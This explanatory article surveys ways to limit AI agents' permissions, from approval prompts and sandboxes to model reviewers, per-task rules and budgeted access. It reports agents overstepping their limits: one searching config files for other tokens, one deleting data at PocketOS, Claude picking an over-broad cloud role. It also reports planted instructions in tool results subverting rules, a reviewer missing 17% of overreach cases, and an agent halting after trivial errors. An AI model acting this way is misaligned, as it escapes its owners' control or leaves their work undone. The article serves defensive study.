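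One prompt per ticket would give the shop 2,000 prompts a day. If each took ten seconds, a clerk would spend five and a half hours a day approving refunds, and would probably stop reading the prompts long before the end. The shop could save most of that time by asking only about large refunds. People seem to look harder at requests that matter, since 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully. Anthropic's users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, although someone may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than dangerous.

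### Setting rules in advance

People could avoid many prompts by deciding once what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

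One group approved or refused every action. Another did so only for the 10 actions a model had flagged. The third wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who decided every action blocked 60%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. The group with a model's help blocked 54%, but its lead over the rule-writers wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

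The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, while the group that decided everything approved 40%. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, people personally approved 133. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but people wrote only 16 such rules.

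The higher approval rate may partly reflect who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information saw no further requests of that kind, so more permissive people answered them. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, and each group had fewer than 50 members. So the study is better evidence that people avoid firm rules than that writing rules makes them less careful.

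Setting rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. It didn't reliably save time in such a short session, because setting up the rules used some of the time saved. The saving should grow over months of use, since people set most rules only once.

### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic's replacement for prompts, auto mode, has a second model review the agent's proposed actions. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing code within the project, go ahead without review. For anything else, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one re-examines them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

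In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In the later experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers had seen, and only six testers refused a command that it allowed.

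In one example of the behaviour Anthropic designed the reviewer to block, an agent runs into an authentication error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. In another, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the reviewer detected the mismatch.

But auto mode leaves the credential unchanged, so an action the reviewer misses can do as much damage as before. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

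Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that they can do little to inspect or control. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly academic. None fully combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time.

### Sandboxes and short-lived credentials

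An agent in a sandbox can run any command without asking for permission, because it can't reach anything outside. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission when an agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic says that each new ability an agent needs takes some configuration, and that anything requiring the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A team could measure the effect of its own limits with Boundary-Bench, a framework that *Permission Denied* (2026) describes. It adds restrictions on network access, files and system privileges to an existing coding test, then compares the agent's success rate and running costs with those of an unrestricted agent.

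A sandbox suits coding because the agent can work on a copy and a person can check the result before it goes live. A refund is different because only the live payment service can issue it. The shop could still sandbox the agent's files and shell commands to keep it from finding stray keys. But the refund request has to leave the sandbox with a credential that works on the live system, and the sandbox can't limit what that credential allows.

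Short-lived credentials have a similar gap, since they do little to limit an agent that works constantly or does damage quickly. A GitHub App, which is a program with its own identity on GitHub, can get tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. If an agent needs production for one hour a week, such a token leaves it without access more than 99% of the time. The refund agent gets a ticket every 43 seconds on average, so if it got a new token for each ticket, it would always have access. An expiry time would not have helped at PocketOS either, because the deletion took nine seconds.

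Another approach is to widen access only when a task needs it, as GitHub's hosted server can. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MCP standard recommends this for agents in general. This approach still requires a decision on each request.

### Rules that software writes

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that can use a language model to write the rules for each task.

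1. The developer writes general rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on changing the shop's bank account.
2. A model reads the user's request and writes rules for that task, for example allowing a lookup of order 5512 and a refund of up to £40 on it.
3. The agent proposes a tool call. Ordinary code compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules, then either lets the call through or blocks it.
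4. After a tool returns a result, a model judges whether the rules need to change. If the order turns out to include a second parcel, the agent may need to look that up too.

Step 3 gives the same answer every time, which a reviewing model can't guarantee. But it enforces whatever rules the models have written, including bad ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that instructions planted in a tool's result could lead the system to loosen its rules in step 4. Parkinson and colleagues say that Progent narrows its rules automatically but needs approval to widen them. That would help, but it would bring back some approval prompts.

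The shop would also have trouble with step 2, because the request comes from a customer, and a model that trusts an attacker's ticket might write rules that allow whatever the attacker asks for. The developer would do better to write one policy for all refunds. *AgentCap* (2026) takes a similar approach. It writes a policy for each kind of work from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and leaves that policy unchanged throughout its tests. The policies could require an agent to look something up before changing it, and could forbid it from holding two dangerous permissions at once. A fixed policy is practical for an agent that only handles refunds, but much less so for a general assistant.

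MiniScope, a system that *Incomparable Minima* also covers, chooses among the scopes a service already offers. It works out which scopes include others and finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the agent plans to do. The user approves that set once instead of approving each call. Suppose the refund agent needs to look up an order, look up the payment and issue the refund, and the services offer these scopes (the costs are invented).

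| Scope | Cost | Look up order | Look up payment | Issue refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Read payments | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Write payments | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each scope *i* has a cost *cᵢ* and a value *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The software minimises the sum of *cᵢxᵢ* while ensuring that every planned call is allowed by at least one chosen scope. Here it selects "read orders" and "write payments", at a total cost of 4. "Read payments" is unnecessary, and the administrator scope would cost more than twice as much.

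Sometimes a task has no single narrowest permission. For example, an agent might be able to find a customer's address either in the order system, which also shows past purchases, or in a directory that also lists phone numbers. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on the weight someone assigned to each. *Incomparable Minima* points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique.

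MiniScope also can't choose a scope that the service doesn't offer, so "write payments" would still let the agent refund any order.

### Can models judge what a task needs?

The AuthBench benchmark tests whether models can write the narrowest set of permissions for a task before an agent starts work. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the most advanced models omitted permissions the task required and granted unnecessary ones. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that some of the unnecessary permissions were sensitive.

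This pattern is hard to fix by telling a model to be stricter or more generous. If the model omits the order lookup but includes the customer list, a stricter one might drop the list but also omit something else the agent needs. The developer would then have to check every policy by hand, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid.

In a related test, Yan had a model identify which tools fall under a rule such as "never delete". It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the model passed its uncertain cases to the user, the misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates would probably be lower on ordinary ones.

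An imperfect prediction can still be useful. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) introduces CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before an agent opens any files, a model predicts which files and commands the task will need. The model receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, so text planted inside a file can't influence the prediction. Ordinary code then makes the prediction an upper limit on the agent's permissions and gives each sub-agent only some of them. For example, a sub-agent that runs tests can't edit the program, even if the test results contain an instruction to do so.

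The researchers planted malicious instructions in 300 runs to compare CapScope with three less restrictive arrangements. The instructions took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with each of the others. CapScope's agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, while the others completed 68 to 72. Agents couldn't ask a user for a missing permission, so CapScope's seven incomplete repairs include any that failed because it predicted too narrow a set of permissions.

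That is a large gain in safety for at most four lost repairs, and a loss that small could easily be due to chance. However, the test used only five Python tasks, all with trustworthy requests from the developer. CapScope can't help if an instruction leads the agent to misuse a permission it needs, and an approved test command can still run malicious code from the project, so the researchers also recommend a sandbox.

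### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

Agents might choose narrower tools if they knew which ones were narrow. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by labelling each tool as read, write or administer, with a cost from 1 to 10. They used eight models and the 544 scenarios built by Yang and colleagues. In some runs they also told the agent to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The agent could ignore both the labels and the instructions.

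The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B. In the table, "too early" means the agent used a high-privilege tool before it tried all the narrower ones.

| What the agent saw | Used a high-privilege tool too early | Finished without any high-privilege tool | Finished at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 18.8% | 96.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% | 93.0% |
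| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% | 90.4% |

Labels alone halved the early choices of a powerful tool but barely increased the share of tasks that the model finished safely. The model usually tried each of the three narrow tools once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool. A second attempt with any narrow tool would have succeeded. Combining the labels with the instruction worked much better, although the model finished 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks than it did with neither.

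Labels giving a tool's response time in the same format didn't reduce early choices in any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege. The labels also take little effort to produce. A model drafted them for all 3,264 tools, and an independent person agreed with 82% of its classifications in a sample of 150. But labels are only text in the agent's context, so an attacker who controls a tool's description could write a false one.

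Caution can also lead to unfinished work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks without the labels or the instruction. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction alone raised its completion rate to 32.0%, probably because it included a direction to retry. A company that measured only excess privilege would rate this model very highly and miss how much work it left unfinished.

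### Charging agents for access

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, goes further by giving the agent a budget. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets. Each borrowed permission uses up some of the budget every minute the agent holds it. If the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed.

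In the researchers' example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. A multiplier then raises the price as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = total weight of borrowed permissions × 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that would be present if the agent were given the permission it is asking for. In the example, the combination is Willison's "lethal trifecta" (untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out), except that a way to change something also counts as the third part.

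| Parts of the combination present | Multiplier | Read | Write | Administer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One of three | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| All three | None | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Suppose a coding agent fixing a public project has already read comments from strangers. One part of the combination is present, so the multiplier is 1.5 and permission to read the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public project adds a second part and raises the multiplier to 3. The multiplier applies to every permission the agent has borrowed, so reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

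An agent that asked for both permissions at once and kept them for 20 minutes would use 240 units. A more careful agent might use 9 units to read for six minutes, then add write access for another six. The rules charge extra for repeated requests, so the second stage uses about 14 units a minute instead of 12, or 84 units in all. The careful agent's total is 93 units, well under half of what the first agent used.

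The ban on combining certain permissions still applies after the agent gives one back. Once the agent has read strangers' comments and then private code, it can't publish anything for the rest of the session, even after its access to the private code has expired. In the researchers' simulated attack, this rule stopped the agent from publishing private code. The budget only limited how many private projects the agent could open, and for how long.

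The refund agent would run into the same rule because it reads tickets from strangers, looks up private addresses and moves money, which are all three parts of the combination. Parkinson and colleagues say that legitimate work of this kind needs either an exception that the owner approves each time or a trusted process that cleans the input first. If the shop chose exceptions, it could again face 2,000 prompts a day.

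The scheme also works only if all of the agent's access goes through the system that charges for it. The agent could use a token left in a file, like the one at PocketOS, without being charged.

Nobody has shown that elastic least privilege works in practice. The 93 and 240 units come from a simulation whose settings the researchers picked to illustrate the idea. The labelling study gives some reason to think agents respond to visible prices, but it didn't test a budget the agent couldn't ignore. An agent might disregard the prices until its money ran out, or save money by leaving tasks unfinished.

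### Whether cost or breadth is the remaining obstacle

Yan's participants could set firm limits with one click, but they mostly put off the decision. They rarely chose broad access either, since only 10 of their 140 rules were "allow". This suggests that people don't leave access broad only because narrow rules are tedious to write.

Developers also tend to say they want limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds, and 56.1% said they would never let an agent act as the computer's administrator. Their behavior looks less cautious. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough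 to allow almost anything.

People may have these habits because they want agents to have broad access, or because these are the quickest way to stop the interruptions. Anthropic could use its own records to tell which, because auto mode removes most prompts while still blocking some actions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August. If far fewer people now turn off the checks, the prompts were probably the problem. If many still do, they may well want an agent that nothing can block, although some will have kept an old setting.

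For now, the evidence suggests that agents get broad permissions more because narrow ones take effort to set up than because people want agents to have broad access. Most of the remaining effort is in deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. Software can already write and enforce a rule easily, but it is less reliable at judging which permissions a task needs, and people often avoid making that judgement in advance. The desire for broad access probably matters more for personal assistants such as OpenClaw than for agents with one job, such as the refund agent.
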